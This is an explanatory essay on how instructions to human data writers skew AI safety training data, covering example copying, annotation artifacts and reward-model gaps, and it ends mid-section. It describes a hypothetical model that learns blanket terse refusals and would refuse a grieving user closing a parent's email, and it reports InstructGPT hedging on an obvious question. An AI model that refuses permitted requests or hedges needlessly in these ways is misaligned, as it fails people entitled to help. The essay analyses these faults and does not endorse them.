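# How instructions given to human data writers shape what safety data teaches

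## What data writers are asked to do, and how their work becomes training data

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to write requests, replies and attacks, and to choose between replies that models have written. They then train their models on the results. Safety data is the part of this material that concerns harmful or sensitive requests. The people who write it are called data writers, and those who label, rate or compare it are called annotators. Often one person does both jobs in the same sitting.

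Each worker gets an instruction packet, which consists of a task description, a question to answer, a screen to answer it on and terms of pay, usually with some definitions and examples. Skew is the difference between the data the packet's designers wanted and the data they got, when the packet caused that difference.

Models now write a good deal of training data, but people still contribute to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists synthetic data among the training sources and describes workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. That figure includes exchanges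 unrelated to safety.

### Four kinds of safety data

The simplest kind of training data is a written reply. A data writer reads a prompt, or makes one up, and writes the answer a good assistant would give. Engineers use these pairs for supervised fine-tuning. They feed the prompt to a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and adjust the model so that each successive word of the human answer becomes more probable. The model learns to imitate the writers, including their phrasing.

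A preference comparison records which of two replies an annotator chose. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards replies that score well. No person needs to read these replies, because the reward model applies patterns in the annotators' choices to prompts they never saw.

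Sometimes writers are asked to produce prompts. In red-teaming, people try to make a model behave badly so that its developers can find and fix the faults. Developers keep some of these adversarial prompts as tests and pair others with good replies for training.

Harm labels are the simplest kind. An annotator reads a text and marks whether it contains violence, for example, or denigrates a protected group. Developers can use these labels to train a classifier that filters data or blocks replies, and also to evaluate a finished model. The choice of question matters even for these simple labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, at first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but replaced that question with narrower ones because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the output.

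That paper describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model and a forerunner of today's assistants, and shows how much a small group can influence a model. About 40 contractors wrote replies to some 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Annotators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and none of this training.

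### One request, from packet to training example

An instruction packet has these parts:

- the task description, which sets out what to write or judge and what it is for
- definitions of terms such as "harmful" or "personal information"
- worked examples, often with a verdict on each
- the question itself, in its exact wording
- the screen: the size of the boxes, the order of the replies, the answers on offer
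- the terms of pay, and the checks that decide whether the work counts

The boundaries of an instruction packet are loose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reproduces much of the packet behind an early Anthropic dataset. That packet included a pop-up with the basic task, a longer page of examples, and a Slack channel where researchers discussed hard cases as they came up. Guidance in a chat channel is part of the packet, though it is seldom archived with the data.

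In a hypothetical case, a company wants its assistant to handle invasions of privacy better. In its instruction packet, it asks writers for a message from someone who wants to violate another person's privacy, followed by the reply a good assistant would give. The packet includes one example, about a man who wants to read his girlfriend's texts, and a rule that replies must decline in under 60 words without lecturing. The company pays per accepted pair, and reviewers reject any reply that is not clearly a refusal.

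A writer on her thirtieth prompt-and-reply pair of the day writes the prompt "How do I get into my ex's email without him noticing?" and the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into someone else's account." The reviewer accepts the reply. An engineer exports the prompt and reply to a file, but not the example, the word limit or the reviewers' rule, which remain on the labelling platform. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that reply to that prompt, and somewhat more likely to give similar replies to similar prompts.

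The file does not specify what counts as similar. The reply is short because the packet capped its length, and it offers no alternative because a reviewer might have seen a helpful suggestion as less than a refusal. The prompt concerns an ex-partner, quite possibly because the example concerned a girlfriend. A model that learns from many such pairs could reasonably generalise to "decline anything about another person's account, briefly, and stop there". It would then give the same refusal to a user trying to close a dead parent's email account.

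Suppose the company later shows an annotator the same prompt with two replies, the flat refusal and a longer one that declines, explains why and asks whether the user feels unsafe. She might pick the flat refusal if asked which reply is safer, but the longer one if asked which she would rather an assistant gave. Either way, the record has the same form, with a prompt, a winning reply and a losing one.

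### What the model never receives

Write x for the prompt, y for what the worker supplies (a reply, a choice or a label), I for the instruction packet and W for the worker. Each item in the dataset is a draw from

p(x, y | I, W)

The packet sits behind both x and y. It affects which situations appear in the data as well as how people respond to them. Training normally uses x and y alone. With enough data, a model that learns to predict y from x approaches an average over every packet and worker behind the dataset:

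p(y | x) = Σ p(I, W | x) · p(y | x, I, W)

where the sum runs over all combinations of I and W. The reward model in Ouyang and colleagues has the same gap. For each comparison, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where y₁ is the reply the annotator chose, y₂ the one she passed over, r the score, and σ a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The function r takes a prompt and a reply. It has no slot for the question on the annotator's screen.

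When a worker makes a choice because of an instruction, that choice looks in the training data like a general rule about prompts and responses. InstructGPT is a likely example. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model began by stating that there is no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to favor hedged answers. They ran no experiment to confirm this. If they are right, an instruction that makes sense for contested questions also led the model to hedge on a question with a fairly obvious answer.

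The formula also implies that confirming this would have taken data from a second packet. If every item came from one packet, I₀, the average contains only terms of the form p(y | x, I₀, W), so the dataset holds no information about p(y | x, I₁, W). "People prefer this reply" and "people prefer this reply when the question is put this way" predict exactly the same records, and collecting more of them under I₀ does not help tell the two claims apart.

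Varying the workers does not show the effect of instructions either. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for annotators whose choices had gone into training. This is decent evidence that the models had not merely memorised particular people's tastes. But all five groups worked on the same project under the same researchers' guidance, so the test varied the workers while leaving the instructions more or less unchanged. The researchers call for more study of how different instructions and interface designs affect the data and, through it, the model.

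Merging data from several packets creates a different problem, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze mathematically in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as any information that affects people's preferences but is not an input to the reward model. One of their examples is the Anthropic dataset, which combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. They prove that standard preference learning, given unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, ranks replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a reply drawn at random from the set, counting a comparison with itself as one half.

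The privacy request shows why that matters. Suppose the possible replies are full help, a refusal with an explanation, and a flat refusal. Annotators told to choose the more helpful reply rank them in that order, and annotators told to choose the less harmful reply rank them in reverse. If 60% of the comparisons come from the first group, full help has a Borda count of 0.57, the explained refusal 0.50 and the flat refusal 0.43. If 60% come from the second group, the order flips. The explained refusal doesn't come first in either case, even if both groups would have given it eight out of ten and the other group's favourite zero, which would make it the clear winner on average score. The outcome depends on the share of comparisons made under each set of instructions, which may be an accident of scheduling.

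Real datasets usually pose less of a problem than this because the prompt often shows which packet produced it, which the formula represents with the term p(I, W | x). Bai and colleagues found that a reward model could learn from both sorts of comparison at once, favouring help when appropriate and polite refusal otherwise, presumably because red-teamers' requests do not look much like requests for cooking advice. Problems should be concentrated where the prompt is misleading, in harmless requests that look like attacks and attacks that look harmless.

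One family of methods does put part of the packet into training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticises earlier methods for using written safety specifications only to generate labels, which left models to work out the intended behaviour from examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the alternative, in which every prompt has a safety category with a corresponding written policy. Engineers show a model the policy text, collect its reasoning and answer, remove the policy text and fine-tune on what remains. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the trained model learns the rule along with the answer. OpenAI needs no human-written replies for this. Including written policy in training is a real gain, but the method does not carry over the screen layout, the examples or the pay behind any human judgements a company still collects.

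### When influence is a fault

Instructions are supposed to shape data. A company that hires people to write refusals has to tell them what it wants refused, and Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Showing that an instruction packet changed the data therefore does not by itself show that anything went wrong. Skew is a departure from what the designers wanted, so identifying it requires knowing what they wanted annotators for.

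Designers often don't state what role they want annotators to play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would if they had the time. Under evidence, annotators supply independent information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under authority, annotators represent the wider public and so have standing to decide how the system should behave, and the designers should accept their decision even when they disagree with it. Each role calls for a different way of collecting data.

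| Role | Whom to choose | A question that fits | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers | One verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict |
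| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of the above | The share who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of the above | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

How to interpret the 60-word limit depends on the writers' role. If their job is to extend the company's judgement, the limit is a style preference that reached the data as intended. If the company wanted to learn how people think an assistant should answer a jealous ex-partner, the limit settled part of the answer in advance, and the short replies are evidence only of the limit. If the writers were meant to decide the matter on the public's behalf, the company overruled them before they began. The run of prompts about ex-partners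 is skew whichever role the designers had in mind, because they wanted prompts about privacy violations in general, including stolen medical records and hidden trackers.

The meaning of the statistics used to judge annotation also depends on what the annotation is for. Bai and colleagues report that their workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. That is a poor result if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' judgment. But if their labels are evidence about community views, the disagreement might be informative, since the researchers could be the unusual ones.

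Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers. Coyne classifies the Anthropic work as evidence because its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but notes that the Slack channel for hard cases reduced the workers' independence. The evidence classification still seems a little generous, because the longer instructions include sample replies with verdicts such as "terrible response". Instructions can ask for independent judgement and then coach it, and Coyne calls design choices that undercut each other in this way self-defeat.

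Vague packets cause their own problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. An annotator told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" has to guess whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or her own. Different people will guess differently, and since nobody records the guess, it becomes another piece of hidden context.

Coyne proposes splitting the judgement into parts and choosing a role for annotators in each. For the email request, people who know about security should judge whether a described method would really open the account, since that is a matter of fact. Whether a reply is insulting depends on what a community finds insulting. The company should decide length and tone. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about whether to help a parent read a fifteen-year-old's messages, so Coyne would accept either the designers' judgement or a representative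 body's, but would not treat the answers as evidence of a correct one. If a packet contains only the question "Which reply is less harmful?", the annotator has to judge all four matters at once, and only a single choice is recorded.

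## How writers copy the examples they are shown

Real writers copy the examples they are shown, as the writers did in the hypothetical privacy dataset with its run of ex-partners. Much of the copying is word for word, which makes it easy to measure. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for it in 14 datasets that crowdworkers had written to test language models. They found that patterns from the examples in the instructions were over-represented in the finished data, which they call instruction bias.

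Most of the 14 datasets are question-answering tests, and none is safety data. For one of these tests, a worker might read a paragraph about a football game and write a question that takes some reasoning to answer. An earlier project had obtained the original instructions from the datasets' creators, so the researchers could compare what writers saw with what they wrote.

For each dataset, the researchers read the instruction examples and noted any sequence of two or more words that recurred. They merged sequences that meant the same thing or overlapped heavily, and kept the most frequent one as the dominant pattern. Writers for MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, saw three sample questions about duration, all beginning "how long did". The researchers widened this to "how long" plus any auxiliary verb, then searched the dataset for matching questions.

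On average, 73% of the instruction examples and 61% of the collected items followed the dominant pattern. QUOREF tests whether a model can work out who or what a phrase refers to. Four of its 11 examples asked for a name, in the form "What is the name" or "What is the first name", as did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. In DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, seven of the ten examples asked how many field goals, yards, points, touchdowns or years there were, as did 62.5% of the questions in both the training and test sets.

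| Dataset | Examples shown | Examples with the pattern | Training items with it | Test items with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULTIRC | 7 | 14% | 38% | 42% |
| DROP | 10 | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| DUORC | 10 | 70% | 85% | 84% |
| QUOREF | 11 | 36% | 57% | 60% |
| ROPES | 14 | 43% | 74% | 21% |
| HYBRIDQA | 17 | 29% | 26% | 15% |
| CLARIQ | 18 | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| WINOGRANDE | 19 | 74% | 63% | 63% |

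In five datasets (MULTIRC, DUORC, QUOREF, ROPES and CLARIQ) the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the examples, although in ROPES this holds only for the training set. Parmar and colleagues point out that these five had relatively many examples, and conclude that adding examples does not necessarily help. That seems right, but the figures don't show that more examples make things worse. The five averaged 12 examples each, compared with about 10 for the other datasets, leaving aside MC-TACO, which has five separate subtasks. WINOGRANDE had the most examples, and its writers did not amplify the pattern. More likely, 18 examples are not much better than five if 13 of the 18 start the same way.

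Some of the amplification is probably due to chance, because there are so few examples. MULTIRC's dominant pattern, "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, occurs in just one of the seven examples, but writers don't need an example to start a question with "what is". A common English phrase that happens to be rare in a small set of examples will look amplified in the data whether or not anyone copied it. QUOREF's amplification is harder to explain this way, because more than half of its questions ask for a name, which is an oddly specific pattern.

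### Whether the pattern belongs to the task

The same doubt applies to the 61% average. DUORC's pattern covers almost any question that begins with "how", "what" or "who" followed by an auxiliary verb, so a high count is weak evidence of copying. Parmar and colleagues think their figures underestimate copying, since they tracked one pattern per dataset and missed most paraphrases. But broad patterns can overstate it, and it isn't obvious which error is larger. The researchers acknowledge that they had no collection of naturally occurring questions of this kind to compare against.

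They argue that the task doesn't dictate the wording, since writers could have phrased their questions in other ways. A question about duration could begin "What is the duration of" or "For how much time", yet 88% of MC-TACO's duration questions begin with "how long". They also compare QASC and HOTPOTQA, which both require a model to combine several facts. "What is" dominates QASC's questions and examples, while HOTPOTQA's questions and examples favour openings such as "In which". If the task dictated the wording, the two datasets should look more alike.

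A small experiment gives better evidence. The researchers asked ten graduate students in language processing to each write five questions for MC-TACO's duration task and five for QUOREF, using instructions either with or without the examples. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without them. "What is the name" appeared in 32% of the QUOREF questions with examples and 8% without. Questions written with examples were also less varied in wording. The duration questions showed four distinct patterns with examples and ten without, and the QUOREF questions showed five with examples and nine without.

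So "how long" is partly natural to the task, since over half of its share would have appeared without the examples. "What is the name" came mostly from the examples, which quadrupled its share. Each percentage is based on at most 50 questions, and the writers were researchers in training rather than paid crowdworkers, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) reports a similar effect in a larger experiment, in which crowdworkers wrote 2,600 paraphrases under different task designs, including different bonus schemes. The most important factor was how the task primed the workers, and the choice of examples significantly affected the variety and correctness of their paraphrases.

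### What models lost

To test whether the copying affects models, Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the datasets, using only items that contained the dominant pattern. They then tested the models separately on items with and without it. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller "base" models averaged 55.9 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it, a relative drop of 24.5%. The "large" models averaged 54.5 and 50, a relative drop of 8.3%.

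The worst case was DROP, where the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8, a loss of 58%. The model did badly on the other questions in DROP because it had not been trained on them, not because they are harder. A model trained on the full dataset did slightly better on them than on the pattern questions (78.9 against 76). A model trained only on "how many" questions probably gets little practice at answering with the name of a player.

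Real training sets also contain items that don't follow the pattern, so the results from full training are closer to practice. In those results, the average loss was 7.1% for base models and 2.6% for large ones. Even then, the test set can hide the problem, because its writers saw the same examples. The base model trained on all of QUOREF scored 86.7 on questions that followed the pattern and 73.1 on the others. Since 60% of the test questions followed the pattern, that averages to about 81. If only 8% did, as when the graduate students wrote without examples, the model would score about 74.

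Comparing 24.5% with 8.3% makes larger models look more robust than they were, because the researchers did not run a large model on DROP, so its 58% loss counts only against the base models. The table below uses the six datasets that both sizes share, with averages recalculated where necessary. T5 and BART are two families of language model.

| Model | Loss after training on pattern items only | Loss after training on everything |
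|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 16% | 10% |
| T5-large | 8% | 3% |
| BART-base | 28% | 10% |
| BART-large | 22% | 10% |

Much of T5's remaining improvement comes from ROPES, whose test set has only 42 pattern items. Without ROPES, T5-base loses 14% after pattern-only training and T5-large loses 10%. On CLARIQ and PIQA, T5-large loses slightly more than T5-base.

T5-large has 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Today's models were trained on so many ways of asking a question that an unfamiliar opening is unlikely to cause errors, and this failure is probably much smaller now. But general knowledge helps a model find the correct answers on the benchmarks. Safety data often teaches a company's policy, such as which requests to refuse and how much to explain, and general knowledge is less help when the data leaves out a boundary that the company drew for its own reasons. A more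 capable model may also be better at reproducing the writers' habits.

There is some evidence that scale does not fill gaps of this kind. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that handle both images and text. People who write captions rarely say how many objects there are or which one is on the left, and the models did poorly at both counting and spatial reasoning. More training data and larger models did not fix this. Changing the instructions to caption writers was more effective. For the same images, captions written under the instructions for two newer datasets contained two to three times as many instances of counting and spatial description as those written under the original instructions. Fine-tuning on captions collected to fill these gaps also improved the models. The parallel with copied examples is loose, because the gaps came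 from the task description rather than from examples, and the captions described pictures.

### Why people copy

Writers may copy examples because it saves effort. A checklist in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) calls this satisficing, which means doing the minimum a task requires in order to save time. A second possibility is that writers treat the examples as the definition of the task. If seven of ten sample questions are "how many" questions, a writer may reasonably conclude that the requester wants that kind. The examples may also act as an anchor, coming to mind first and making other ideas harder to think of, even when the writer wants to avoid them.

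Psychologists have tested the last two explanations against each other. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked students to draw creatures for an imaginary planet. Some first spent 90 seconds looking at three sample creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. In one experiment, the researchers told one group that the samples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable. They told another group that such samples restrict creativity, and asked for drawings as different from them as possible. On average, each of the three features appeared in 16% of the creatures drawn by students who saw no samples, 25% by students who saw them without comment, 44% by the group told to conform, and 33% by the group told to be different.

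The students told to be different still copied the examples, so a wish to please can't fully explain the copying. But the group told to conform copied the most, which means deliberate imitation adds to the involuntary kind. A data writer whose work must pass review is probably more like that group than any of the others.

Those samples all looked alike, and a related experiment found that people copy uniform examples more than mixed ones. In *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999), students invented words for categories such as fruits and weapons. One group first saw six made-up words per category that followed a common rule, such as fruit words that all had three letters and one syllable and ended in D. Another group saw six mixed words per category, and a third saw none. The two sets of examples differed only in how alike they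 were, and everyone who saw examples was told not to copy any aspect of them. The students' own words matched the rules 37% of the time after consistent examples, 18% after mixed ones and 16% after none. This effect is probably the best explanation of why CLARIQ's 18 examples did so little good, and it is a reason to rotate varied examples among writers.

Students who saw mixed examples still picked up word endings from the experiment as a whole. When the examples were left on display so that students could check what to avoid, they remembered the rules better but copied just as much.

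All of these participants were students. In *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) repeated the creature task with 81 paid crowdworkers. Workers who saw no samples used 0.39 of the sample features per drawing, compared with 0.57 for those who saw samples once at the start and 0.64 for those who saw them again halfway through. A data writer with examples at the top of every page is in a similar situation to this last group.

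In the same study, independent raters also judged the drawings from workers who saw samples early, or twice, to be more creative than those from workers who saw none, although the workers who saw samples produced fewer drawings. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) found a similar trade-off across 43 design studies. Examples led people to explore fewer categories of idea, but their ideas were more novel, especially when the examples were few and uncommon. This trade-off suits an engineer who needs one clever design, but it is worse for a dataset meant to cover a wide range of situations, because better individual items don't make up for missing categories.

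### Checking examples for sameness

*LINGO* (Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool that helps people who write instructions notice this kind of repetition. The tool shows how much wording a task's definition, examples and data items share. One of its measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts have in common divided by the number of distinct words across both. The tool also groups data items by their overlap with the examples and plots GPT-3's accuracy on each group. In a demonstration, GPT-3 did better on items that closely resembled the examples. Instruction writers can edit an example and see how the figures change.

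Sixteen computer science students tried LINGO and mostly liked it, though some of the novices found the number of measures overwhelming. Its main limitation is that it compares instructions with data that already exists. Rewriting an example in the instructions makes it less similar to that data but leaves the data unchanged, so a lower similarity score doesn't mean better data. Testing whether the data improves would require giving the new instructions to writers, which the study did not do. The tool also removes very common words before it compares texts, which would probably erase patterns like "what is the". Some participants noticed that they could lower GPT-3's accuracy, which LINGO counts as progress, by making the instructions sound strange.

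### Applying this to safety data

People who write safety data probably copy their examples in the same way as the writers for these benchmarks, though the percentages don't transfer. They also get a short set of examples and have many items to write, and there is no obvious reason they would copy less when the subject is stalking rather than football.

Safety data could be more vulnerable in one respect, because writers may copy the content of examples without repeating their wording. Parmar and colleagues counted only repeated wording, but the people drawing creatures copied content, such as legs and tails. In a safety prompt, the equivalent content is the kind of victim or harm, and the examples in red-teaming instructions may narrow both. A search for repeated phrases would not reveal that a thousand differently worded prompts were all about jealous partners.

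In the benchmarks, most of the copied wording was in questions that the model had to read. When a data writer copies the opening of a sample refusal into a reply, the model learns to produce that wording itself. If the company then uses the same packet to collect its test prompts, the model will score well on the situations in the examples, but the score will be a poor measure of how it handles other situations.

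## How the writing task leaves traces that give away the label

Writers also produce patterns that no example showed them. When one person has to write both a "right" item and a "wrong" item, they are doing two different tasks and write differently for each. The difference can become an annotation artifact, a feature left in the text by the way researchers collected it. A model can use the artifact to predict the label without solving the task. Safety datasets often contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones, or good replies with bad ones, but the clearest evidence of artifacts comes from tests of reading and common sense.

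### Right and wrong endings

The story cloze task tests whether a model can follow a simple story by having it choose the right ending from two options. Crowdworkers wrote about 50,000 five-sentence stories. For a separate set of stories, the designers showed other workers only the first four sentences and asked each to write one right ending and one wrong one. Both endings had to include a character from the story and sound sensible on their own.

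The designers had tried to rule out shortcuts. One person wrote both endings to a story, so a model could not exploit differences between writers, and nine baseline methods did no better than chance. A year after the task came out, the best published score had only just passed 60%.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) used a simple classifier to judge story endings without seeing the stories. It used the length of each ending, short runs of words and strings of four characters. In the runs of words, the researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech, which hid most of the subject matter. The classifier was right 64.5% of the time when it judged endings one at a time, and 72.4% when it could compare a story's two endings with each other.

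No single clue was strong. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings had more adjectives and more uses of "and", while wrong endings more often opened with a name and more often used negative words such as "hates".

Each writer supplied both endings, so personal style can't explain these results. In the notation p(x, y | I, W), the worker W stays the same while part of the packet I changes. The InstructGPT cannonball case lacks this comparison. Some of the difference between the endings was unavoidable, because a wrong ending has to describe different events. But the runs of words alone, with most of the subject matter hidden, still gave 61.2%.

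Writers left different traces even when both tasks asked for a fitting ending. The classifier was 68.5% accurate at telling endings people wrote for their own stories from right endings people wrote for someone else's. People finishing their own stories wrote longer endings (11 words on average) and used more exclamation marks.

Schwartz and colleagues suspect that the tasks put writers in different states of mind. They point out that wrong endings share some features with lies, which earlier studies found to contain fewer pronouns and more negative language. They didn't test this, and a simpler explanation may be enough. Someone continuing a story can write "she" and add a detail, but someone writing an ending that doesn't fit has to start afresh.

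Better instructions might reduce the problem. Writers for COPA, another test of common sense, had instructions to keep both alternatives as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. The story cloze classifier scored 53.2% on it, close to chance. COPA has just 1,000 items, though, so the classifier may have had too little data to find the clues.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

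In natural language inference, a model is given a premise and must classify a second sentence, the hypothesis, as definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption without the photo and asked for one new caption of each kind. This produced about 570,000 pairs. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

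The label describes a relationship between two sentences, so neither sentence should reveal it alone. A partial-input baseline checks this. Researchers train a model on only part of each item, here the hypothesis, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. If the hypothesis h carried no information about the label l, then

p(l | h) = p(l)

and no model that saw only h could beat the guess. A model that does beat it on new items has found a shortcut. SNLI's design makes the result easy to interpret. Every premise came with a request for all three labels, so the premise gives almost nothing away, and always guessing one label is right about a third of the time.

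Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35% for guessing.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied a neural version of the test to ten datasets. In two of them, SNLI and MultiNLI, people had written the hypotheses. In five others, people mostly just labelled pairs that someone else or a program had put together, and in the last three, software had converted data from other tasks.

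| Dataset | Pairs | Role of people | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 3,400 | Little or none | 50% | 50% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | Labelled | 85% | 85% |
| SICK | 10,000 | Labelled | 57% | 57% |
| MPE | 10,000 | Labelled | 42% | 42% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | Labelled | 60% | 67% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Labelled | 57% | 63% |
| SPR | 150,000 | Little or none | 65% | 87% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Little or none | 57% | 61% |
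| MultiNLI | 425,000 | Wrote hypotheses | 35% | 56% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | Wrote hypotheses | 34% | 69% |

The two datasets with human-written hypotheses show two of the three largest gains, which fits the idea that writing leaves more traces than labelling. But they are also the largest datasets, and the four with no gain are the four smallest. A model trained on 10,000 pairs may fail to learn clues that are present. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation to be a strong clue in SICK, where Poliak and colleagues' model showed no gain. A poor score on a partial-input baseline is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of such clues.

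A good score can also come from general knowledge, which is not an artifact, or from an artifact that no writer caused. SPR's hypotheses are statements such as "Experts were sentient", and a model can get many of them right using the general knowledge that experts are people and campaigns are not. In FN+, software replaced words with supposed paraphrases. Wrong paraphrases often produced bad grammar, so clumsy sentences tended to carry the label "not entailed".

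Researchers still use the method on newer models, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). Developers can adapt it to preference comparisons by hiding the prompt.

### Telltale words

To find out which words gave the answer away, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word w appeared with each label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

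In one count of SNLI hypotheses, all 52 that contained "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 that contained "sleeping". In MPE, where people labelled the hypotheses but didn't write them, the figures for the ten words most closely tied to contradiction were between 50% and 67%.

The words suggest how the writers worked. The premises describe photos, which usually show people doing things. A writer who needs a false caption can say that the person is asleep or use the word "nobody", and either will contradict almost any activity without the writer having to think about the particular one. Gururangan and colleagues found similar habits for the other labels. For captions that had to be true, writers replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For captions that might be true, they added something the photo couldn't settle, such as a motive ("because") or an adjective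 ("tall", "sad"). Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Some of this is instruction bias. SNLI's guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with three sample captions:

- true: "There are animals outdoors"
- possibly true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"
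- false: "The pets are sitting on a couch"

"Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" became signs of neutral captions. But the sample contradiction contains no negation. Writers probably came up with "nobody" and "no" themselves because the task asked for something false, so a different example might not have prevented them from using those words.

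These clues made models look better than they were. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The last figure may slightly understate the model's ability, because the hard items are the ones where the clues mislead. Deleting the easy items from the training data can create new clues. If developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral items and becomes a clue that an item is not a contradiction.

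### Telling the writer from the task

Individual writers have habits, and a few people often produce most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. When they gave a model the identity of each item's writer, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance.

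A model could also identify the most prolific writers from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five writers in CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI's top writers.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from writers who had written none of the training data. For groups of five occasional writers in OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed.

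A drop like that could also mean that the new writers' questions were harder. To check, the researchers took each dataset's five most prolific writers in turn, moved 10% to 30% of that person's items from the test set into training, and kept the training set the same size. If the questions were just hard, a few more of them should not help much. Accuracy barely changed in MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been missing the writer's habits there.

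MultiNLI helps separate the effect of individual writers from the effect of the task. Its writers are hard to tell apart and models generalize fairly well to new ones, yet the label can still be predicted from the hypothesis alone far more often than it should be. Hundreds of people must have left much the same clues because they were given the same task.

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets. This helps catch personal habits, but it won't catch clues like "nobody", because new writers with the same instruction packet will probably use that word too.

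### Prompts that ask for stereotypes

Writing tasks can bring out prejudice as well as habits of style. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked at which words SNLI's writers used when the premise mentioned a particular group. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

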